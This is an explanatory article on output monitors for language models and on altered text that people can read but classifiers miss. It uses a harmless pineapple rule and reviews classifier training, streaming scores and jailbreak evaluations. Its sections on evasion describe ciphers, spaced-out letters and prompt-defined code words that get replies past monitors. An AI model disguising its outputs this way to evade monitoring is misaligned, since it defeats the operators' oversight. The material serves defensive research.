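# Output monitors and transformed text that people can still read

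## What an output monitor is, and which text it can miss

An output monitor is an automated system that reads a language model's replies and flags or blocks any that break a rule. Companies that run chatbots add monitors because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will still answer some of them when the user words the prompt cleverly enough (a jailbreak). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for working on monitors at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

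Most monitors work from text, and the surface of a text can change while its meaning stays the same. A person can read "p1neapple" as "pineapple", but a filter that searches for the exact spelling "pineapple" will miss it. Transformed text is text whose surface has been changed but whose content a person can still recover. Monitors for language models have the same problem with it that spam filters had twenty years ago.

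### One exchange, from prompt to reply

In this example, an operator forbids its chatbot to mention pineapple. The rule is deliberately silly, so that nobody is harmed if the forbidden content appears in full. A user asks the chatbot which fruit goes on a Hawaiian pizza.

An input classifier, which reads only the user's prompt, can run before the chatbot does any work. A simple one finds no mention of pineapple in this question and lets it through. The guarded model, the language model whose replies the monitor checks, then processes the prompt and writes its answer piece by piece. As it writes, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier called a probe can read those instead of the words. An output-only classifier reads just the reply, while an exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt.

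Monitors also differ in when they run. Some score the reply while the model is still writing and can cut it off in mid-sentence. Others wait for the whole text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a third option, in which a slow and careful monitor sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without delay and the company can still step in if the monitor flags it. Operators also combine prompt and reply checks to save money. In the pipeline of *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter scores each prompt and rejects the worst outright, and the pipeline checks replies only to prompts with a middling score. A harmful reply to a prompt that looks innocent therefore goes unchecked.

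Three kinds of system can fill these positions. The oldest is the trained classifier. Developers collect thousands of texts, label each one safe or unsafe, and train a model to tell the two apart. As OpenAI points out, such a classifier is never given the rule and has to infer it from the labelled examples. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also learn from examples, but a language model generates those examples from written rules. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the written policy along with the text and returns a verdict, so a developer can change the policy quickly, without retraining. Judges are slower and more expensive than classifiers, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its policy-reading model.

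Probes require the least extra computation of the three, because the guarded model has already computed the activations they need. Kramár and colleagues describe theirs as a small logistic regression or neural network trained on the hidden states of the model it guards. They study only prompts and leave probes on replies to future work. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at Ant Group, presents probes that score a reply as the model produces it, for 29 open models.

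### From characters to a verdict

A computer represents "pineapple" as a sequence of nine code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The Latin letter a is number 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it in most fonts is number 1072. Much transformed text depends on readers seeing the same shape where the computer has two different numbers.

Most monitors first split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than working on code points directly. A common word may be a single token, but the same word with a digit or a stray full stop in it becomes several tokens, all different from the original. Older filters had no way to relate the two versions. Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) explains that such a filter treats a drug's name and two respellings as three separate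 items, so what it learns about one doesn't help it recognize the others. Modern language models handle respellings much better because their training data includes many misspellings, but they too start from tokens.

From the tokens, or from the activations, a classifier computes a score. Kramár and colleagues write the decision for a probe as follows, where X stands for the activations, f for the probe, b for a constant, and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

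flag the text if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

Someone has to choose the threshold, τ. An LLM judge can avoid the need for a threshold by answering only yes or no, as the prompted judge in the same study does.

Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10,000 replies mention pineapple, and the monitor flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate, the share of forbidden texts it misses, is 10%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags, is only 1%, but more than half of its alarms (99 of 189) are false.

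Operators of popular chatbots therefore tend to set a monitor's threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Kramár and colleagues give the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they pick a threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set theirs so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A transformed reply can still look suspicious and get through, as long as the transformation lowers its score below a threshold chosen to limit false alarms on harmless traffic.

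The simplest pineapple monitor searches the reply for the string "pineapple", scores 1 if it finds the string and 0 if it does not, and blocks anything above 0.5. The rule forbids any mention of the fruit, but the search covers only one spelling of one English word. A better monitor catches more of what the rule forbids. Keyword searches can also flag text they shouldn't. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used keywords to detect when a model had refused to answer, and found that the detector had recorded a refusal where the model had given a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties.

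### Three readers

Transformed text is a problem for an output monitor when three things are true of the same reply:

1. The guarded model can write it.
2. A person can recover its content.
3. The monitor scores it below the threshold.

If any one of these conditions fails, the problem goes away or becomes a different one. If the model garbles the answer while writing in the unfamiliar spelling, little content is left to worry about. If no person can understand the result, nobody learns anything from it. And if the monitor flags the text, it has worked as intended.

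*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) expresses the second and third conditions mathematically for social-media posts. U is the expected share of people in a given community who correctly infer the meaning of a text after d units of alteration, and D is the probability that a detector flags it. Someone who wants to reach an audience unnoticed looks for the d that maximizes U × (1 − D). Both U and D fall as d grows, so the danger lies where D has already dropped but U has not. Almost the only requirement on the writer is that the altered text keep its meaning, which a human can easily ensure. A language model may fail to meet this requirement, so the first condition covers it.

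U depends on which community "a person" belongs to. For example, "ananas" is an ordinary word to someone who knows French but may confuse other readers. The tools available to the reader also matter. Few people can read base64, a standard scheme that rewrites any data in 64 plain characters, but free software can instantly turn it back into English, so it falls under the second condition.

Transformed text is easy to confuse with two older ways of hiding a message, steganography and encryption. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) separates concealment systems, which hide the existence of a message, from "true" secrecy systems, which use a cipher to hide the meaning of a message that everyone can see is there. Concealment is now called steganography, and an outsider who looks at the cover text, perhaps a holiday letter, notices nothing unusual. "True" secrecy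 is encryption, and an outsider cannot read the result without the key. Transformed text usually looks odd, but people can still read it. It is meant to shut out machines, which Fillies and colleagues call an inversion of classical cryptography, where the aim is to shut out human eavesdroppers while machines go on processing the message.

The boundary with steganography is unclear in one case, where the prompt sets up a private vocabulary and the reply uses it. The reply on its own may then look ordinary, as in steganography, and the prompt works rather like a key. Here, though, the operator also has the key, because the prompt is in the same conversation. Whether the monitor receives the prompt is a design decision.

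### Four classes of transformed text

A rough sorting helps, because the classes differ in what it takes to get the plain text back.

| Class | The forbidden fruit, transformed | What recovers the plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | p1neapple; p i n e a p p l e | A table of look-alikes, or rules about spacing |
| Encodings and layouts | cGluZWFwcGxl (base64); the word written downwards | The right decoder, or a view of the page |
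| Changes of language or style | ananas; "the spiky fruit with the leafy crown" | Knowledge of the language and of the world |
| Substitutions that make sense only beside the prompt | "Put the guest on the pizza", after a prompt that defines "the guest" | The prompt |

The first class is the best documented. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) describes ten kinds of altered characters and spacing found in public Facebook posts and earlier research, and demonstrates them on the sentence "Please like and share". They include accented look-alike letters, swapped neighbouring letters, missing vowels and invisible zero-width spaces. Some are ordinary typing mistakes. A monitor cannot tell these from deliberate changes, but it does not need to in order to read the text.

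Unlike encodings, which replace every character by a fixed scheme, layouts keep the characters and change their positions. The best evidence on layouts comes from pictures of text. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from four social networks, and their annotators judged 240 of them to be both toxic and deliberately altered to get past moderation. Nearly half of those had scribbles over the words, which plain text cannot reproduce, but about 15% ran the writing from right to left, and a few stacked it vertically or bent it into a circle. People can still read these layouts with a little effort, but software that processes characters in their stored order gets nonsense.

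Changing the language or style of a text introduces no surface errors. "Ananas" is correct French, and a description of the fruit in rhyming couplets would be correct English. A lookup table can't help because there is nothing to correct, so the monitor must identify what the passage is about. Such text also shows where the rule is vague. For example, whoever wrote the policy must decide whether a riddle whose answer is "pineapple" counts as a mention.

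Text in the fourth class defeats a monitor that reads only the reply, even if the monitor interprets everything it reads correctly. Anthropic reports that testers got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the dangerous part of the answer looked like cooking. Cunningham and colleagues add that many disguises, including base64, can be decoded without the prompt. The remedy for the fourth class therefore doesn't help with much of the second, and vice versa.

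Researchers only partly know how hard each class is for current language models. Fillies and colleagues altered twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation using seven strategies, each at five strengths. They asked seven models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the original words. When characters were swapped according to familiar conventions, GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the greatest strength. When code words replaced the most important words, it missed 80% of the statements at the second-greatest strength. But after a single code word, the same model could recover the original word in only 40% of cases, so people might not have understood much of the text it missed either. The study used language models in place of human readers, so it did not test the second of the three conditions on people.

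### Precedents in spam filtering and moderation

Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, defines a spam filter as an automated tool that recognizes spam to prevent its delivery, and calls the purposes of spammer and filter "diametrically opposed". Spammers had a strong motive to respell words, and their customers could still read them. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005), Lee and Ng listed twelve disguised words from real messages, including "mort gage", and found that a popular generator of hand-written patterns missed six. They argued that collecting more examples would not solve the problem, because there are practically unlimited ways to misspell a word.

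Their alternative was to restore the text before classifying it. Their program used a dictionary of about 45,000 words and a table of probabilities for how a spammer might render each letter, based partly on which characters look or sound alike. Given a garbled line, it searched for the sequence of real words most likely to have produced it. It restored 796 of 849 disguised words from actual spam, or 94%, but processed only 240 characters a second. Virus Bulletin's *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* accepts that restoring the text first gives the best accuracy, but objects that it is too slow for a company with tens of millions of messages a day. Converting text to a standard form before classifying it is now called normalization, and people still disagree about the processing time it requires.

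Unlike spammers, many people who respell words on TikTok have done nothing wrong. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 creators who use algospeak, the habit of altering or replacing words so that a platform's algorithms will not react to them. One was a sex educator, and another reviewed books and avoided writing "murder" when a novel had one in it. The creators said they were protecting harmless videos from unjust removal, though 19 volunteers' descriptions of their own conduct are not strong evidence about how other people use algospeak.

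*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) reports larger numbers that support the same conclusion. Zhao examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, and counted only cases where Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, as when the second character of the word for "elf" became an L. This happened at least once in about 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos. Zhao then restored a sample of the captions to plain Chinese and ran them through two commercial tools that warn creators about sensitive words. The tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had disguised in the sample, so the other 110 would have passed both tools undisguised. A vice president of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has said that many of the supposedly banned words are rumours, but creators still alter them. A monitor that treated odd spelling as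 evidence of wrongdoing would therefore flag many people who are trying to avoid rules that do not exist.

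## How a streaming output classifier scores a reply

If odd spelling doesn't prove wrongdoing, a monitor has to catch forbidden content in altered text while letting harmless altered text through. One approach is to train it on many examples of both. Anthropic built its 2025 constitutional classifiers this way, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process, from writing the rules to stopping a reply at a particular token. Anthropic has since replaced this system. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called it "last-generation" and reported that attackers could get past its output classifier by having the model disguise its replies. The successor still learns from examples produced by the 2025 method, so the older system is still worth examining.

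A streaming monitor runs while the model is still writing. *FreoStream* (2026) gives a general definition. At each step, the monitor takes the user's prompt, the tokens written so far and the newest token, and returns a judgment (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The first unsafe judgment ends the reply. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier fits this definition except that it never received the prompt, which went to a separate input classifier.

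### From written rules to training examples

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list forbidden and permitted kinds of content. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the system (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The pineapple monitor's rules might forbid naming the fruit or describing it so that a reader can identify it, and permit discussion of mangoes, pine trees and pizza with mushrooms.

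A language model then turns the rules into examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one that has never been trained to refuse, to write prompts across all the categories and then harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removed any refusals, because a polite refusal labeled "harmful" would train the classifier to flag refusals. Adding examples generated from the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained a fixed pool of harmless text. A classifier that can tell near misses from real violations can use a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms.

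The next step, augmentation, targets transformed text. The developers made altered copies of the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, varying the operator's standing instructions, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. Each change is meant to preserve the meaning, so the copy keeps the original's label. For example, "Top it with pineapple" is still labeled forbidden when translated into French, and "top it with mushrooms" is still labeled permitted.

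The harmless copies are as necessary as the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open constitutional classifier for prompts whose developers at first translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by including every language in both the harmful and harmless examples, and they applied encodings and formatting changes to both sets too.

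Anthropic's input classifier doesn't have to decode some disguises, because its template treats the disguise itself as a violation. The classifier is meant to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a private language, whatever the message contains, and any conversation too garbled to understand. As a result, it also blocks a child who wants to practise a secret alphabet with the chatbot.

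The last step is to fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on the labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues got the best results by starting from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. They suspect that assistant training leaves a model with a broader definition of harm than the classifier's rules. Such a model might classify all talk of explosives as harmful, for example, when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

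### Training on every beginning of a reply

A streaming classifier has to judge unfinished replies, and it does this badly if it was trained only on finished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe this as a gap between training and use. Sharma and colleagues avoid the gap by training on every prefix of a reply, from the first token alone to the full text. Each prefix gets the label of the full reply, so the classifier learns to predict from the opening whether the full reply will be harmful.

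The classifier is a language model with a value head, a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into one number, z. Applying the function σ from the previous section to z gives the estimated probability that the full reply is harmful.

In their tests, asking the language model for a verdict in words was more accurate than using a value head for both input and output classifiers, though the difference was smaller for output. They used verdicts in words for the input classifier, but chose the less accurate value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler. A value head gives a score at every token without generating any extra text.

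Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a reply of T tokens it is

L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, pₙ), summed over n = 1, 2, …, T

Here y is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₙ is the classifier's estimate after the first n tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability:

BCE(y, p) = −y · ln p − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

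For a harmful reply, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. L_next is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which measures how well the network predicts the next token. It acts as a regularizer, a term that helps preserve the network's language ability while it is trained to fit the labels, and λ sets its weight.

### Per-token scores and the cumulative maximum

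The loss does not specify how to compute pₙ from the value head. The simplest choice is the score at the current token, σ(zₙ). The alternative is the cumulative maximum, the highest score at any token so far. The table applies both to an invented reply, with a threshold of 0.8.

| Token | Score at this token | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ham | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| and | 0.05 | 0.05 |
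| pine | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| apple | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| then | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| bake | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| it | 0.20 | 0.92 |

In live use, the choice doesn't affect where the reply stops. The system blocks at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold, which is "apple" in both columns, and the last three rows show only what would have followed. But running the classifier on the finished text and checking the final score would give different results, because 0.20 is below the threshold and 0.92 is above it.

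The choice matters most in training. If the label is "harmful", the cross-entropy summed over the eight tokens is about 14.9 with per-token scores and 12.0 with the cumulative maximum. The difference comes from the last three tokens, where the per-token version penalizes the network when its score falls after the forbidden word. If a harmless reply produced the same eight scores, the false alarm of 0.92 would add 2.5 to the loss with per-token scores, but about 10.1 with the cumulative maximum, which carries the score forward to the three tokens that follow. This matches deployment, where one false alarm cuts off everything after it and the system cannot undo the decision.

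The cumulative maximum has a drawback of its own. At each position, only the highest-scoring token so far sends a correction back through the network, and this can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

pₙ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₙ) + ω · (highest score so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 three-quarters of the way through training. By then the network has had a stable start and can learn under the rule that matches how it is used.

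Blending still leaves a loss on harmless words in harmful replies. In the harmful example, "Add ham and" accounts for 10.4 of the loss under either rule. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two replies that share a harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. The opening then appears in training once with each label, so the loss is lowest when the classifier scores it at 0.5. Li and colleagues address this with a training set of 29,000 prompts and replies, annotated to show where in a reply the harm lies. Their monitor learns from both these annotations and the label for the whole reply.

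Cunningham and colleagues keep the labels for whole exchanges and change the loss. They weight each token's penalty by a softmax, which gives most of the weight to tokens whose score is already high. Leaving out other details of their method, applying this weighting to the table puts 80% of the weight on "apple" and less than 1% on the first three tokens together. The network can then score an innocent opening as innocent with almost no penalty.

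They also average the raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens in training, and use a running average in deployment, so that a single spike does not block a reply. This suits harm that extends over many sentences, such as laboratory instructions, much better than it suits the pineapple rule. Even averaging over just four tokens would lower the peak score in the table to 0.59, and the reply would get through unless the operator lowered the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues developed both changes for probes, which stream in the same way.

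Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for the input and output classifiers by trying different combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the system could flag at most 5% of single-turn conversations in the WildChat collection. They ran this search on their own jailbreak dataset, which could make later results on the same data look too good, but the effect is probably small because they chose only two thresholds.

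### Where transformed text gets past each step

Augmentation can leave gaps in the classifier's training data. If no training example resembled a given disguise, the value head may fail to detect it, and the score stays low from the first token to the last. Anthropic ran a public demonstration of the system in February 2025, and its announcement lists ciphers and encodings among the most successful ways to get past the output classifier. Another successful method was to replace the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word such as "water". More training on altered text would help little there, because only the prompt reveals the substitution.

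A transformation can also spread the evidence over many tokens. "Pineapple" takes one or two tokens, while "p i n e a p p l e" takes about nine, each a harmless letter. Suppose the scores climb from 0.05 to 0.70 over those nine tokens. They never reach the threshold of 0.8, and neither rule adds them up. Averaging them doesn't help either, because the average of scores below a threshold is also below it. The network itself has to combine the evidence. Each score depends on all the tokens so far, so if the network can read spaced-out words, its score may jump to 0.95 at the final letter. If it can't, changing the stopping rule won't fix the problem.

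Even a classifier that understands the text perfectly can flag a reply too late. In a riddle about a banned fruit, every clue but the last may also fit a mango, which is allowed, so the score should stay low until the last clue arrives. By then the user has seen the other clues. How much this delay matters depends on what the rule prohibits. If it prohibits a single word, the user has the word as soon as it appears, but someone who wants a long prohibited procedure gains little from its first line.

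Sharma and colleagues tested whether harmful text reaches the user before the output classifier stops a reply. They took 10,000 full replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.70%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attempt, they cut the reply at the first token that scored above the threshold, leaving what a user would have seen. A language model then compared each fragment with an unrestricted model's answer. It flagged 117 fragments as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

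That rate is low partly because the 10,000 attempts include all those that the input classifier had already stopped, which could not leak anything. The rate among replies that the output classifier had to cut off must be higher, and the paper does not give it. The figure also holds only if the software stops a reply as soon as the classifier flags it. In an earlier test with human participants, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one attack look far more successful than it was.

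### The automated evaluation

For the main automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on rules about chemical weapons and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote jailbreak attempts for ten forbidden questions by combining techniques from published work and Anthropic's own testing with text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. This removed prompts transformed so heavily that the model could no longer answer them, which therefore failed the first of the three conditions for transformed text to be a problem.

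The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. An attempt succeeded if the answer was harmful after a grading model decoded it, so a harmful answer did not count as safe just because it was encoded. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions. The classifiers were built on the smaller Haiku model, but they also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet working as an LLM judge, even when the judge reasoned step by step or had 32 worked examples in its prompt.

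These percentages describe the two classifiers together, and in a separate comparison the input classifier accounted for most of the improvement. They are therefore weaker evidence about the output classifier than they seem. The same caution applies to the part of the test most relevant to new disguises, for which Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations missing from the training augmentation. Oddly, the output classifiers did better on these than on the familiar attempts.

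The paper offers two explanations. First, the unfamiliar transformations changed the prompts, so the replies may have been in forms the output classifier had already seen. Second, the unfamiliar attacks tended to make the guarded model less capable, and its muddled answers may have looked more suspicious. The held-out set is therefore a fair test of how an input classifier handles new transformations, but a weak test of how an output classifier does.

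Three scaling experiments used the same kind of data. At a fixed false-positive rate, the classifiers caught more jailbreaks with larger base models (across five sizes), with more training data, and generally with more kinds of transformation used for augmentation. The augmentation experiment used only a quarter of the training tokens, so its trend may not hold at full scale. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and held-out attempts also narrowed as the model grew.

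### A general skill or a longer list

The benefit of adding transformations has two possible explanations. The classifier may learn something general, such as looking past the surface of a text, and apply it to transformations it has never seen. Or each added transformation may only cover one more of those used in the test. Either would make the curve rise, but only general learning would help with a new transformation that isn't in the test.

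*HaloGuard 1.0* expects only the second. Its training pool has more than 210,000 examples with mechanical changes such as encodings, look-alike letters and odd spacing. The paper says these are meant to keep common disguises within the training data "rather than to teach arbitrary decoding". It also reports that training in English alone was not enough, because early versions missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English.

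In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small monitor with 0.6 billion parameters on Russian and English text, applying eight transformations to both harmful and harmless examples. They then tested it on Russian prompts with eight transformations, three of which were not used in training. The monitor missed 4.1% of the harmful prompts in their original form, 4.6% in lower case and 7.0% in capitals. Those two transformations were new, but they were similar to the random capitalization used in training. The third new transformation rewrote the prompts informally, and the monitor missed 30.7% of those.

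A monitor can learn a transformation so narrowly that it often misses a slightly different version. One of the eight transformations imitates someone typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, which replaces each letter with the English character on the same key. The training and test data accidentally used conversion tables that disagreed on six letters, and the monitor missed 67.5% of the harmful prompts in this form. After the developers aligned the tables and rebalanced the training mix, it missed 12.5%, though the rebalancing may account for some of the improvement. In another experiment, they removed the keyboard examples from training altogether, and the share of misses on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other transformations did not make up for the missing examples.

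Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found a similar split in a general text classifier that is not a safety monitor. Training on some kinds of manipulation cut the success rate of unseen manipulative sentences from 33% to 3%, but it cut the success rate of unseen character changes only from 25% to 20%.

Other kinds of generalization are easier to find. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on spotting AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody had asked for. The models improved 75% as much as they would have with direct training on the new task. Resistance to prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to mislead the monitor, also carried over to the new task.

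This transfer had side effects. Some models began to flag neighbouring topics that their instructions did not cover, which Martin and Roger call overflowing. For example, a monitor for pineapples would start to block mangoes too. Other models kept answering the old question when given a new one about similar text, which Martin and Roger call sticking. When asked whether a user was French, such a model went on reporting cyberattacks. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems. The study varied tasks and subjects, not spelling or encoding, so it shows that monitors can apply a judgment about content to new tasks and subjects, but not that they can read text disguised in a new way.

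One explanation fits all these results, though no experiment has tested it directly. Training on labelled examples teaches a classifier how to score content that the underlying language model can already interpret. It helps little with text the model cannot interpret, unless there are enough examples to teach the new form. The probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), for instance, scored close to chance on ciphers that the underlying model could not interpret. If this explanation is right, augmentation should generalize well to a new language or a familiar kind of misspelling, but badly to a newly invented alphabet.

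Lengthening the list can also make the monitor flag more harmless text. Oblakov and colleagues added training data in six rounds, and the shares of transformed harmful and transformed harmless prompts that the monitor flagged tended to rise and fall together. The final version flagged 5.3% of a set of harmless prompts in their original form and 26.2% of the same prompts typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Because they kept the model at 0.6 billion parameters throughout, they could not tell whether the data or the model's size caused the problem. Sharma and colleagues saw the gap narrow in larger input classifiers, which suggests that size is at least part of the cause.

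## Limits on transformed text: human readers, model accuracy and filtering theorems

Training a monitor on more kinds of altered text can also cause more false alarms, so a developer needs to know how much of that text is worth catching. That depends partly on how much alteration human readers and the guarded model can handle. Researchers have measured both limits, though seldom on the long replies that a monitor has to check. Theorists have asked whether some harmful text must get past every monitor, and two of their results seem at first to rule out output monitoring altogether.

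### Reading altered text at sight

One measure of legibility is how much an alteration slows readers down. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences in which some words had neighbouring letters swapped, as in "pienapple". The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives the main result as an 11% slowdown when the swapped letters were inside the word, and adds that people often don't notice such misspellings. Swaps at the beginning or end of words slowed readers more. According to *jumbled letters*, a summary on a personal website, people read 255 words a minute with normal text, 227 with swaps in the middle of words, 189 at the end and 163 at the beginning. *Reading without spaces*, a later eye-movement study, describes the reading as still fairly fluent, although people's eyes rested longer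 on the words and went back to them more often.

These alterations were mild. Rayner and colleagues were responding to a popular internet claim that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Few people would recognize "plpaenipe" as "pineapple", even though its first and last letters are in place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit makes the same point with its own heavily jumbled examples, but offers them as an impression rather than a measurement.

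For a monitor, how much of the content a reader recovers is a more useful measure than reading speed, because someone who badly wants a forbidden answer will put up with reading slowly. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) had a program replace characters in English sentences with look-alikes, and asked six university employees and students to write out the originals. They scored each answer by its edit distance (the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or change to correct it) divided by the length of the longer text. Writing "pineaple" for "pineapple" would give an error rate of 1/9, or about 11%.

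Even when the program had an 80% chance of replacing each character, the readers recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. When it only added accents, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, about the same as the 72.5% of unaltered sentences they copied without mistakes.

One version of the program chose substitutes purely by shape and altered digits as well as letters. The readers found numbers especially hard to recover, a weakness that the average doesn't show and that matters for instructions. In a sentence about Hawaiian pizza, a reader can guess that an altered word is "pineapple", but can't tell from the context whether an altered baking time is 12 minutes or 17.

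In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) showed paid annotators two altered versions of a single word, without context and with the original hidden. They asked which version was more legible, or whether both or neither were legible. Three annotators judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of the pairs, and two of the three did for another 43.6%, so people largely agree about what they can read.

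They then trained a model on these judgments. Given a picture of the altered word beside the original, it predicted with 87% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.91 whether people would find the altered word legible. (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) A simpler model, which used only the share of letters changed and each substitute's rank in the list of look-alikes, was right 68% of the time. Counting altered letters is therefore a poor guide to legibility. This complicates the formula of Fillies and colleagues, in which both human understanding and detection depend on a single amount of alteration, d, because two spellings with the same d can differ greatly in how easily people read them.

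Seth and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because readers normally have the rest of the sentence to help them. Together with the results of Eger and colleagues, this suggests that people can read most of the look-alike spellings a monitor might meet. Neither study tested people on long technical passages, foreign languages, riddles or code words.

### Reading with a tool or a key

The main limit on encodings such as base64 is how accurately the guarded model writes them. People read these encodings with software, so eyesight isn't a limit, but a decoder tolerates far fewer errors than a person does. If the model leaves out the second character of "cGluZWFwcGxl", the base64 form of "pineapple", a decoder returns gibberish or an error message, whereas most people would barely notice a missing letter in "pineapple" itself.

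A monitor can run any public decoder that the reader can, but reading code words requires a key, which the monitor has only if it receives the prompt.

### What the model loses

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers. Both attacks split the request into pieces and had the model obfuscate its reply. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

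Blind guessing would score 25%, so the raw scores understate the loss of accuracy. Assuming the model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, it could answer about 66% of the questions normally, 32% under the milder attack and 10% under the harsher one. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure separately how much of the loss came from piecing the question together and how much from disguising the reply. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the figures don't cover code words.

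A toy calculation shows how such losses could add up over a long task. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each as hard as a GPQA question, and fails if any step is wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰:

- normally, 0.742¹⁰ is about 5%
- under the milder attack, 0.49¹⁰ is about 0.08%
- under the harsher attack, 0.323¹⁰ is about 0.001%

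The milder attack reduces accuracy on one question by a third, but it makes a perfect run of ten about 60 times less likely.

Real tasks don't follow this formula closely. Their steps are rarely independent, and in the extreme case where all steps succeed or fail together, the three results would be 74.2%, 49% and 32.3%. A user may also notice a mistake and ask again. With three independent tries at each step, and a user who always recognizes the right answer, the chance of completing the task under the milder attack rises from 0.08% to 24%. Real steps are harder than the test questions in that they don't come with four answer options, but many are much easier than graduate-level science. The calculation is a reason to test whole tasks, but its percentages are not estimates of risk.

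Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this kind of loss a name and a definition. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when a jailbreak succeeds:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy counts only prompts that the model did not refuse, so a jailbreak doesn't get a high tax just because the model often refuses. By this formula, ignoring refusals, the attacks on Claude Opus 4 had taxes of 34% and 56%.

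Few people can tell whether the answer to a dangerous question is correct, and testing it properly would itself be dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get the answers. In another test, they reworded school arithmetic to mention bombs or drugs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to discuss. They compared this with the same arithmetic about unicorns and magic potions, so that the strangeness of the story would not count as part of the tax.

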